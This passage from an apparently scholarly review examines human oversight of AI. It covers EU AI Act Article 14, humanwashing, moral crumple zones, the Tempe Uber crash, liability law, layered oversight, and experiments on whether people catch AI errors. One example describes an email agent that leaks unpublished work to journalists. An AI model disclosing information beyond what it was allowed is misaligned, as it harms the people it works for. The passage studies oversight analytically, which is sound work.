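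Laux also insists that the essence of oversight is keeping technology under human control, so poor performance by overseers is not in itself a reason to remove them. Others reach a similar position by appealing to dignity. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list protecting the dignity of the people affected as one of several human roles besides correcting errors. Legislatures make comparable choices elsewhere. For example, a country can keep juries without first showing that they are more accurate than judges.

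This choice seems legitimate, but it justifies less than governments may want. It supports having a person who actually considers the case and can decide it, which may not describe a rushed official with a risk score. If that person makes more mistakes, the applicants she wrongly refuses bear most of the harm. A legislature that accepts this trade-off shouldn't also tell the public that the human is there to make decisions more accurate.

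### "Humanwashing"

Companies and commentators make that kind of claim too. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word for language that makes an AI system look as good as possible by mentioning a human without disclosing awkward facts about what the human does. They model the term on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how green they are.

They blame the word "loop" in particular. In a control loop, information goes from sensors to a controller and instructions go back to the machine, so a person in the loop helps to steer it. But when a colleague promises to "keep you in the loop", you expect to be told what is happening and probably to do nothing about it. The phrase "human in the loop" therefore lets a company suggest that a person has control when that person may only receive information. Wilson and colleagues add that most decision systems have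 no loop in the engineering sense, because the decision doesn't normally go back to the sources of the information.

The critics propose asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. A safety engineer would ask the hospital much the same questions about its CT tool.

The worry about reassurance has some support from an online experiment by Naomi Aoki, cited by Laux, which found that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is still involved. Wilson and colleagues don't measure how often companies exploit this trust, and they overstate the legal incentive to do so. They write that the GDPR's right of access applies only to solely automated decisions. People can generally ask for their personal data however an organisation made its decision, and only the right to certain extra information about the automated logic depends on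 the decision being solely automated. European courts have also begun to examine what the human reviewers actually did. In an Amsterdam case, Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had contributed much.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person operating it can take the moral and legal blame despite having had only limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation is protected.

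Madeleine Clare Elish, then at the research institute Data & Society, develops the idea from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but it too wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor.

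In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other aircraft.

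Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover causes an accident, no certified component has failed, so the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its software indicated that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had. The press blamed the computer, and patients or their families sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that investigators had months to look into the accidents before the public heard of them, and that the technicians could not see the fault. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which the operator could see that something was wrong.

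She chose her cases to illustrate the process, so they show how it works but not how common it is. She writes about public perceptions, mostly American ones, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. Later authors have applied the idea more widely. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who becomes the human in the loop for a medical chatbot and then takes the blame for failing to catch a dangerous recommendation.

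### A death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the operator.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the last seconds from the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), published in November 2019. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had not programmed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It gave its first warning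 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Nobody could have responded usefully to that warning. But the operator's job was to watch the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause; her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were watching their instruments but got the wrong information.

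The NTSB also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works. It treated the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's self-driving software was in control. The NTSB listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

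Only the operator was criminally charged. In March 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability also fell on Uber's employee and that the company escaped all legal liability. This is misleading, because Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. A settlement isn't a finding of fault, but it is hard to say that Uber left its employee to bear the civil consequences when it paid one.

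The Tempe crash therefore only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The operator neglected a duty she could have performed that night, and it seems reasonable to hold her partly responsible. The objection is to how the criminal law distributed the blame. Uber decided how many people to put in the car, how to supervise them and which braking systems to leave on, but the operator, who made none of those decisions, was the only person charged.

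### When blame is easy to assign

Chiodo and colleagues argue that some arrangements make this outcome more likely. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause to ask an outside source a question, then continue with the answer. In their account, the human is the outside source.

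They call it trivial monitoring when the person can stop the program or let it finish, but can't change its result. In an endpoint action, the program finishes its work, then hands over to a person, whose answer is the final output. In an involved interaction, the program and the person go back and forth, with no fixed limit on the number of questions. They class the Tempe car as trivial monitoring and would presumably class a radiologist's signature as an endpoint action.

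More interaction with an AI system gives people more chances to notice a problem and steer the system away from it, but makes it harder to work out afterwards who contributed what. When a person only presses "approve" at the end, anyone can identify the decision and who made it. So blame is easiest to assign when the overseer has relatively little influence.

Chiodo and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, but the mathematics doesn't establish that. Computability theory shows that a program can solve more problems with some kinds of questioning than with others, but not whether a court could reconstruct a conversation from its logs. Still, an organisation that wants a clear record of who approved what may end up choosing a role in which approval means very little.

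One of their examples, which doesn't involve AI, shows that the last human action can be a poor guide to what went wrong. When the fire alarm at Notre-Dame cathedral went off in April 2019, the message didn't specify where the fire was. The employee on duty was on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic. The employee then called his manager instead of the fire brigade, and more than half an hour passed before anyone called the brigade. He made a mistake, but the procedure required someone to climb for six minutes and find the fire before calling for help, so it would have caused a delay even if he had done everything right.

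Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. In 2006 the House of Lords held that when a worker had breathed in fibres at several workplaces and nobody could tell which exposure had caused the cancer, each employer was liable for its share of the risk. (Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later that year, so that a victim could recover full damages from any one employer.) A court could similarly make a developer and a deployer each pay for the risk they created, without proof of whose contribution was decisive. Chiodo and colleagues would make an exception for overseers who were malicious or seriously negligent, which might well have covered the operator in Tempe. They add that designers should also build in protection against such behaviour.

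### What negligence law could ask

Negligence law asks whether someone took reasonable care, and the answer depends on what counts as reasonable for an overseer. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, starts from a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

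*B* < *P* × *L*.

In practice *P* has to be how much the precaution would reduce the probability of harm. Suppose a hospital could give its radiologists protected reading time at night for €60,000 a year, and a serious missed bleed costs €1 million. If the extra time cut the yearly chance of a miss from 30% to 10%, it would save an expected €200,000, and under the formula the hospital would be negligent not to provide it. If the chance fell only to 28%, the expected saving would be €20,000, and the hospital would not have to provide it. The hospital therefore can't tell what it owes its patients until it knows how much its oversight reduces the risk.

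Nanda Min Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues that the burden on an individual can become practically infinite. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns no human can see, a doctor who is legally required to verify its output will almost inevitably breach her duty. Social workers who use predictions about child welfare also risk blame either way, for ignoring the data if they override the system and for enforcing its bias if they follow it.

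Htin would therefore place the main duties on organisations. Deployers would have to design the work around what people can do and train staff on how the system fails. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. Both would have to monitor the system in use and report failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised process for managing risk.

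This would direct attention to the people who make most of the important choices. But the defence Htin proposes for developers would treat compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. If a standard mainly requires documents, a developer could use paperwork to protect itself, much as the agencies Green describes use an official.

Laux is more willing to hold overseers themselves liable. He suggests that lawmakers consider allowing claims against them for intentional or negligent failures where no such claims yet exist, and notes that doctors already face them. Liability could give a careless auditor a reason to do better. But it would create the crumple zone that Elish describes if it fell on someone without enough time or information, so a court would need to establish what the overseer could have done before asking whether she should have done it.

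The European Union has, for now, moved towards holding manufacturers liable. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Wilson and colleagues note that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that a human was involved. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If the technology makes a defect or its link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. A patient could use these rules against the vendor of a defective CT tool. If the tool worked as the vendor had promised but the hospital gave one tired radiologist forty scans to check, the patient would still have to rely on national negligence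 law.

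## Do the three fields describe the same person?

Suppose a hospital needs a job description for whoever oversees its AI tool for CT scans. A lawyer would list qualifications and powers. An HCI researcher would describe what the person has to notice and understand while working, and a safety engineer would specify a task, a time limit and an acceptable rate of failure. A radiologist could fit all three descriptions, but she could also fit only the lawyer's.

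The fields share some words. Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026), in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, point out that Article 14 takes its "stop button" and "human-machine interface tools" from computer science, particularly HCI. They also call legal oversight an "institutionalized fiction" that symbolises human control, partly because AI systems work on data that humans cannot read. That goes too far for the CT tool, whose overseer can look at the scan herself. Despite the shared words, there are real differences between the fields, which are easiest to see by taking the five abilities in Article 14(4) one at a time. The matches in the table are approximate.

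| Ability in Article 14(4) | Nearest concept in HCI | Nearest requirement in safety engineering | What is lost in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access and situation awareness | An accurate model of the process and the automation, which feedback keeps up to date | *Timing.* A radiologist who took the training in January may know nothing of an update in March. |
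| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Appropriate reliance | A check that doesn't repeat the mistakes of the thing it checks | *The step from awareness to behaviour.* She can know about the bias and still follow the tool. |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Explanations and displays that this particular person understands | An alarm with one clear meaning and a set response | *Judgement.* Engineers try to leave little to interpret, but a score of 0.8 has no set response. |
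| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Causal power and self-control | A correct action within a stated time, with an estimated failure rate | *Freedom to choose.* A legal power becomes a task at which she can fail. |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A working control that she can find and use in time | A safe state that the system can reach before harm occurs, if necessary without her | *The person.* An automatic stop may satisfy the engineer and leave her nothing to do. |

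The row on overriding probably matters most in practice. Under Article 14, the radiologist must be able to reject the tool's output, whether or not it is wrong. If she rejects a correct output, an HCI researcher would record a failure of appropriate reliance. A safety engineer would worry more about times when she should have overridden the tool and didn't. A lawyer checking whether she could override the tool would find no problem in either case.

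Point (b) is the hardest to translate between the fields, because the law goes no further than awareness and the other two fields do. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of the penalties that courts could enforce over AI oversight, describes one failure in clinical decision support as exactly what point (b) "anticipates and cannot prevent".

The fields also differ over how long somebody remains an overseer, so they can disagree about whether the same person is one. A radiologist with the right training and full authority might be exhausted by four in the morning. Legally she is still the overseer, because the hospital assigned her the role and hasn't taken it away. Under the best-known HCI definition, she may have stopped being an effective one around midnight, when she lost the self-control that the definition requires. A safety engineer wouldn't judge from one night and would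 want to know how often radiologists on night shifts miss what the tool missed. The law looks at whether she was appointed, HCI at her condition, which can change within a shift, and safety engineering at average performance over many shifts.

### What happens if she does nothing

Baum and Laux try to remove some of this confusion with a causal test based on what happens to an output if the person does nothing. With someone in the loop there is no output, and with someone on the loop the output takes effect anyway.

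They point out that the usual scales of automation don't show this difference. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the step from approval at level 5 to a veto at level 6 looks like any other, but it changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. If the person has fallen asleep, for example, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone on the loop who is also systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and to intervene if necessary, and who is in a position to do both, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. They concede that "substantially" is hard to define precisely, since there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough.

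An overseer of this kind will leave most outputs alone. Baum and Laux argue that her watching still matters, because she would have stopped a defective output if there had been one. A safety engineer would agree and ask how often she would have stopped it. The definition requires her to be prepared, but it doesn't set a success rate.

### Why an approval click is not oversight

On this account, a mandatory approval click is not oversight. This is uncontroversial when the click is a rubber stamp, which protects nobody, but the definition excludes careful approval too. Baum and Laux hold that a person acting as an overseer is never a necessary step in the ordinary decision process. A radiologist who studies every scan for five minutes before signing is therefore taking part in the diagnosis. If she also oversees the tool, she does so in a separate role, by watching how it behaves and stepping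 in when it goes wrong.

This can look perverse. Suppose one hospital sends out the tool's draft report automatically unless a radiologist objects within an hour, while another sends it only after she approves it. Only the first hospital puts her on the loop for the report, yet most patients would surely prefer the second, because if she is called away, their report will be late rather than sent without anyone having read it.

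Baum and Laux could accept all of this, since they are classifying arrangements and say only that well-prepared people on the loop may protect patients better than a perfunctory signature. Their point is most useful as a warning to a hospital that offers its signatures as proof of oversight. It fits the statute less well, because the two-person rule for face matches puts people in the loop yet appears in an article entitled "Human oversight". A police force would be unwise to tell an inspector that those confirmations have nothing to do with oversight. This doesn't refute Baum and Laux, who say they aren't trying to explain the Act's own terms.

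### Before, during and after

Baum and Laux distinguish three times when someone on the loop can intervene. In synchronous involvement, she can act before an output takes effect. In asynchronous involvement, she reviews what the system has done, perhaps from weekly logs, and changes how it will behave in future. In anticipatory involvement, she sets limits before the system acts.

Human involvement is synchronous if it happens while the decision at hand can still be changed, however long the review takes. If a company holds a day's decisions until somebody has reviewed the batch, the review is synchronous. The senior radiologist's audit of reports some weeks later is asynchronous because the reports have already gone out and the audit can't change those decisions.

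Anticipatory involvement comes closest to how a safety engineer thinks. A car's automatic emergency brake acts too fast for anyone to correct it, but a person could adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count such an adjustment as involvement on the loop, rather than simply as design, if it concerns a particular use of the system and the person can revise it after seeing the results. For the CT tool, a committee might limit the software's reordering to adult scans and review that limit every quarter.

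This third kind matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, sorting messages, drafting replies, declining minor requests and arranging meetings, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each action, she might as well answer the messages herself. If she only looks at monthly patterns, she may find out too late that the agent has been telling journalists about unpublished work. The paper proposes that she write down in advance the rules and values the agent must respect and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. She would then inspect its logs and stated reasons afterwards, and revise the instructions.

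Baum and colleagues connect this to Sheridan's five functions of a supervisor. With an agent, monitoring suffers most, so the supervisor has to put more work into planning and instructing beforehand and learning afterwards. They also explain why she can't delegate as a manager would. A manager can ask a subordinate whether he understands why confidentiality matters and correct him if he doesn't, and years in the profession will have taught him much of it. The supervisor can't rely on either with an agent, so she has to spell out what a colleague would already know.

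It is uncertain whether the law allows for such a person. Baum and colleagues think their proposal is arguably in line with Article 14, and it lets her intervene in the cases the agent has to refer to her. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a less optimistic assessment, because Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. The person who writes the instructions may understand the agent very well and still have no realistic chance to override a particular action before it takes effect. She would then have most of the abilities in points (a) to (c) but little of the ability in point (d).

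### When the user is also the overseer

Under these definitions, one person can be both in the loop and on it. The driver of a partly automated car, for example, might be the only one who can set the destination and also the one who takes over if the software fails. Baum and Laux think this is sometimes unavoidable, because the only plausible overseer is already doing the task. But someone who has to act for a process to run is part of that process, which makes it harder for her to look at it critically. Baum and Laux acknowledge that doing the work also keeps her engaged and familiar with the cases, an advantage that a full-time overseer lacks.

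The most worrying version of the conflict can arise whatever the overseer's formal role. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. The system issues alerts by itself, and she can change its thresholds or override its priorities, so she is outside the chain that produces the alerts. After long use, however, her own sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the system, even when she overrides it. A radiologist who has worked with the CT tool for five years may similarly have learned to look hardest at the areas it tends to flag. An organisation chart would show her as independent, and she might sincerely believe she is.

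Baum and Laux offer two remedies and say that neither removes the tension. The hospital can add an independent overseer at another level, such as an auditor who doesn't use the tool, or design the system to show the radiologist where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark. To get that benchmark, the hospital might have a colleague read a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's output. The auditor is easier to arrange but helps only later patients. The comparison could help the current patient if it appears before the radiologist signs her report, which it usually won't for an emergency scan at night.

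### Layers of oversight

The first of these remedies is the main idea in the framework by Gaube and colleagues, including Baum and Laux. It separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who do the job with it, and the rules and schedules they work under. The oversight layer contains people with the separate goal of reducing risk, and their own tools and organisation. These people monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and watch what follows.

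Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs. Systemic overseers look across many cases, and may have the system retrained or change how people use it. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. (The framework defines compliance oversight as monitoring in real time, but its own hospital example relies on periodic audits and incident reports, which seems more realistic.)

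Their hiring example shows why one person could hardly do all of this. Applicants record video interviews, and software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, particularly for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. The hiring manager uses the scores to choose whom to invite and is also the real-time overseer. A tool warns her about transcription errors and bad audio, so she can ignore a score and assess that applicant herself. She is unlikely to notice that scores for a whole group have fallen. A technician who watches results by group can spot the drop, and a compliance officer, who relies on reports from the other two, judges whether it is unfair.

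The person at each layer loosely resembles the overseer described in one of the fields. The hiring manager is much like the user in an HCI laboratory, the technician watches a process as a control-room operator does, and the compliance officer resembles the overseer lawyers describe. This may explain why people in each field find the others' overseer slightly odd.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a different distinction, between control and oversight, and Article 14 includes both. They use "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for either review after the event or policy and governance, which works by detecting failures, correcting them, or giving an organisation reasons to avoid the next one. They base the distinction partly on research about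 company boards, in which oversight means monitoring other people's activities and "not doing things directly".

In this vocabulary, the powers to override and to stop a system are forms of control, although the Act calls them oversight. The two overlap in what Manheim and Homewood call "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and uses control when something goes wrong. But using one word for both makes it easy to miss that a hospital can have good oversight without control. It could audit its reports thoroughly and investigate every incident but have no way to hold back a wrong output, so the audits would not help a patient whose bleed was missed.

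Conversely, a radiologist may have full power to intervene but never detect a problem. Manheim and Homewood consider the ability to detect failures essential to all oversight, and they note that human control fails whenever harm occurs before a person can understand the problem and react.

Manheim and Homewood also admit that the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If an inspector at the end of a production line rejects faulty goods, one can describe the same line as an automated process that the inspector oversees from outside, or describe the line and inspector together as a single system with a human in the loop. They say that the choice belongs to management, although it can affect how people then run the factory. Baum and Laux similarly admit that the result of their own test depends on which process one has in mind.

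### The accounts applied to the CT scan

Here is how the people around the CT tool come out under each account.

| Who does what | Causal position and timing | Layer | Control or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading radiologist signs the report | In the loop | Task | Control |
| The reading radiologist moves up a scan that the tool left low in the worklist | On the loop, synchronous | Real-time oversight | Control, following active oversight |
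| The senior radiologist audits past reports | On the loop, asynchronous | Systemic oversight | Oversight |
| The clinical safety officer looks for drift | On the loop, asynchronous | Systemic oversight | Oversight |
| A committee restricts the tool to certain patients | On the loop, anticipatory | Systemic oversight | Oversight in making the rule, control in applying it |
| A compliance officer checks that the hospital uses the tool as approved | On the loop, asynchronous | Compliance oversight | Oversight |

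The accounts agree well about everybody except the radiologist who reads the scans. She appears twice, with different labels, for things she might do within the same minute. The labels therefore apply to her actions, and a hospital that wants to know whether she is "the overseer" has to specify which action it means.

Even her signature can be read in more than one way. If the output is the diagnosis, she is a necessary link in producing it, not an overseer. If the output is the tool's draft wording for the report, the tool has produced it without her, and she acts on the loop by correcting it. Gaube and colleagues take the second view and list a radiologist's changes to the tool's report among the interventions of a real-time overseer. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, but it can affect what a hospital records. Under the first reading, a count of signed reports is no evidence of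 oversight. Under the second, the hospital could count corrections but would still need to find out which were right.

The layers are more helpful than the causal test in deciding whom to employ. They show that a hospital with only a reading radiologist has nobody looking for drift. The causal test is better at catching a role that exists only on paper. If the software locks the order of the worklist, then under the framework the hospital could still write "real-time oversight: reading radiologist" in its template, but by the causal test she isn't on the loop for the worklist.

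None of the accounts reconciles the fields' definitions. After the hospital has divided the work, a lawyer can still ask whether each person has the necessary authority, an HCI researcher can ask whether each understands what is on the screen, and an engineer can ask how often each fails. Dividing the role does solve the narrower problem that hardly anyone can both read a head scan at night and follow a tool's performance over a year.

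### Does anyone have the whole picture?

When people divide the work of oversight, each sees only part of the evidence. Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients with a bleed each month. Its CT tool flags 90 of them, misses 10 and raises 10 false alarms, for a total of 100 flags. After an update, it flags only 80 of them, misses 20 and raises 20 false alarms, so the total is still 100. A safety officer whose dashboard counts alerts will see no change.

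Now suppose ten radiologists share the scans and find every bleed the tool missed. Each found about one a month before the update and finds about two now. If misses occur at random, a radiologist who averages one a month will see two or more in roughly one month out of four, so none of the ten has much reason to be alarmed. But the department's total has gone from 10 to 20. If the average were still 10, a total of 20 or more would occur by chance in only three or four months out of a thousand. The radiologists together therefore have strong evidence that the tool has become worse, although each alone has almost none.

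The hospital can solve this with little effort if the radiologists record each miss and somebody adds up the records. Gaube and colleagues' framework includes such links, through which an overseer in one layer can pass information or a request for action to another. As in hiring, they list diffusion of responsibility among the risks. Air traffic control, another of their examples, shows how much organisation the links can require. Controllers can override the software in their own sector, supervisors look across sectors, and engineers turn what controllers report into technical specifications. The control system logs every action. Even there, Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can fail if the division of responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors is unclear.

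Adding up the records counts only the misses that the radiologists find. A bleed that both the tool and the radiologist miss goes uncounted until the patient comes back or an auditor rereads the scan. If the radiologists have come to focus on the same areas as the tool, these shared misses will increase.

Article 14 appears to allow a hospital to divide the oversight role among several people, since no single person needs all five abilities. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for companies that also leaves the choice open, listing the developer, the recruiter or another designated role as possible holders of responsibility for oversight. But the checklist also covers whether a human remains in control of individual decisions, and a developer who only reviews monthly figures does not control them.

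The power in point (d) has to be available "in any particular situation", so someone must be able to act on the output at hand. If a hospital assigned oversight only to the senior radiologist and the safety officer, both would be well qualified, but neither could use that power in time. It is safer to assign the reading radiologist as well, even though this gives her conflicting roles, and to keep the other two as a check on her and on the tool.

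Article 14 does not specify how the overseers should share what they know. Article 26 requires the hospital itself to monitor the tool and report risks, which it can do only if a staff member has the job of collecting what the others have seen. Neither article requires the hospital to create that job. Even if everyone it assigns has the abilities listed in Article 14, the hospital could go for months without finding out that its tool now misses twice as many bleeds.

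## Can overseers detect the errors they are meant to catch?

Even a hospital that has filled every oversight role, and has someone combine each person's observations, depends on those people to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, but few test this ability directly. Most participants are users who make the decisions themselves, and researchers score their final answers without recording which of the system's errors they noticed.

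The experiments are still relevant to oversight when they compare a tool's results with and without people, since this shows whether people make the tool safer. Comparing people's decisions with and without the tool shows only whether it is useful to them. Studies that make both comparisons tend to find that the tool helps people, but their results on whether people make it safer tend to be discouraging.

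### Amateurs with a risk score

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees an algorithm's estimate of the risk. In the best-known early experiment, from June 2018, Green and Chen gave a version of this task to 554 people recruited online (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019). All the participants were users, and none was acting as a judge.

Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each was to be arrested or miss a court date if released. The courts had in fact released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew what had happened. About half of the participants also saw the algorithm's estimate. Green and Chen scored each forecast as

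1 − (*forecast* − *outcome*)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.75 whatever happens. Better scores earned more money, up to $2 on top of a $2 fee.

| Who made the forecast | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the algorithm's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
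| The algorithm alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Among defendants who kept to the terms of their release, the false positive rate is the share whom the forecast had marked as likely to break them, using a 50% threshold. Seeing the algorithm's estimates clearly improved people's forecasts, but those forecasts were still worse than the algorithm's own. Of the people who saw the estimates, 24% beat the algorithm over their 25 cases and 64% did worse.

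Participants had little chance of improving on the algorithm's estimates, because each profile contained only the five facts the algorithm had used, plus the defendant's race and gender. A participant who departed from an estimate was mostly reweighing the same five facts. Participants tended to raise the estimate for defendants with previous arrests, convictions or missed court dates, and so counted these twice. Black defendants had more of these on average, and participants raised the estimate in 30% of forecasts about black defendants, compared with 22% of those about white defendants.

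Green and Chen found a second disparity, in how far the algorithm moved people's forecasts. They measured this influence on a scale where 0 means people ignored the algorithm and 1 means they adopted its estimate. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's own unaided forecast, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports a later experiment on the same kind of task. The disparity in influence appeared again. However, participants did not deviate upwards for black defendants and downwards for white ones, as participants in earlier work had, so the evidence is stronger for the second disparity than for the first.

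The most worrying result for oversight is that participants judged both their own accuracy and the algorithm's poorly. More confident participants had made worse forecasts, and participants' ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw. Rating the algorithm was a hard test, though, because they had only twenty-five cases to judge it on. An overseer who doesn't know when she is right, or when the system is, has no good basis for choosing between them.

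Professionals don't necessarily behave like this. Green and Chen also describe an evaluation of Kentucky's courts, which from 2011 had to consider a risk score in every pretrial release decision. The tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, then drifted back towards its old level. These judges showed the reverse of automation bias. We can't tell whether they were catching errors, because nobody can observe what the defendants they detained would have done if released.

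### When the person is better than the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

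People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second effect is small. If results followed a bell curve, the average combination would land at about the 41st percentile of what the better of the two achieved alone. This effect is also an average over very different experiments. The combination beat both people and AI when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

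Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the divide with two tasks from a single line of experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate.

| Share of correct answers | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

The AI alone made 27 errors in every 100 answers in both the hotel review task and the bird picture task. With people involved, errors rose to 31 in the hotel reviews but fell to 10 in the bird pictures. The bird task is a fairly clear case of people catching a machine's errors, and they did it because they were good at recognising birds, without special training in oversight.

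Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. An example shows why less skilled people struggle with that decision. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by researchers in the field, gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the question is always yes or no, and a doctor's errors are independent of the tool's, they will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the tool will be right in 18 of those. A doctor who always follows her own judgement therefore corrects 8 errors and adds 18. She can improve on the tool only if she can identify the disagreements in which she has unusually strong evidence. Disagreement alone is a poor reason to override the tool, though it will rarely seem that way to the doctor.

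In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. These people were users, and some were anonymous online workers. The comparison with the better performer is also a demanding standard where the law or professional ethics rules out leaving the decision to AI. A hospital in that position may care more about the first result, that its doctors do better with AI than without it.

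Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, and found much the same pattern in almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 comparisons, people did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents searched for the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The newer figure therefore deserves less confidence than the older one, but it does not suggest that more capable AI has solved the problem.

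The 2024 analysis found that showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, whereas the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. The later finding is exploratory, and it concerns how much the AI helped people, which could rise simply because they followed good advice more often.

Other experimental evidence gives little reason to expect explanations to help people spot bad advice. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine opinion piece by researchers, describes an experiment they ran. Participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Walter (2023), a policy brief, cites a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could neither identify nor improve incorrect recommendations. The two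 accounts may well describe the same experiment, so counting them as separate evidence would be rash.

### Discriminatory recommendations

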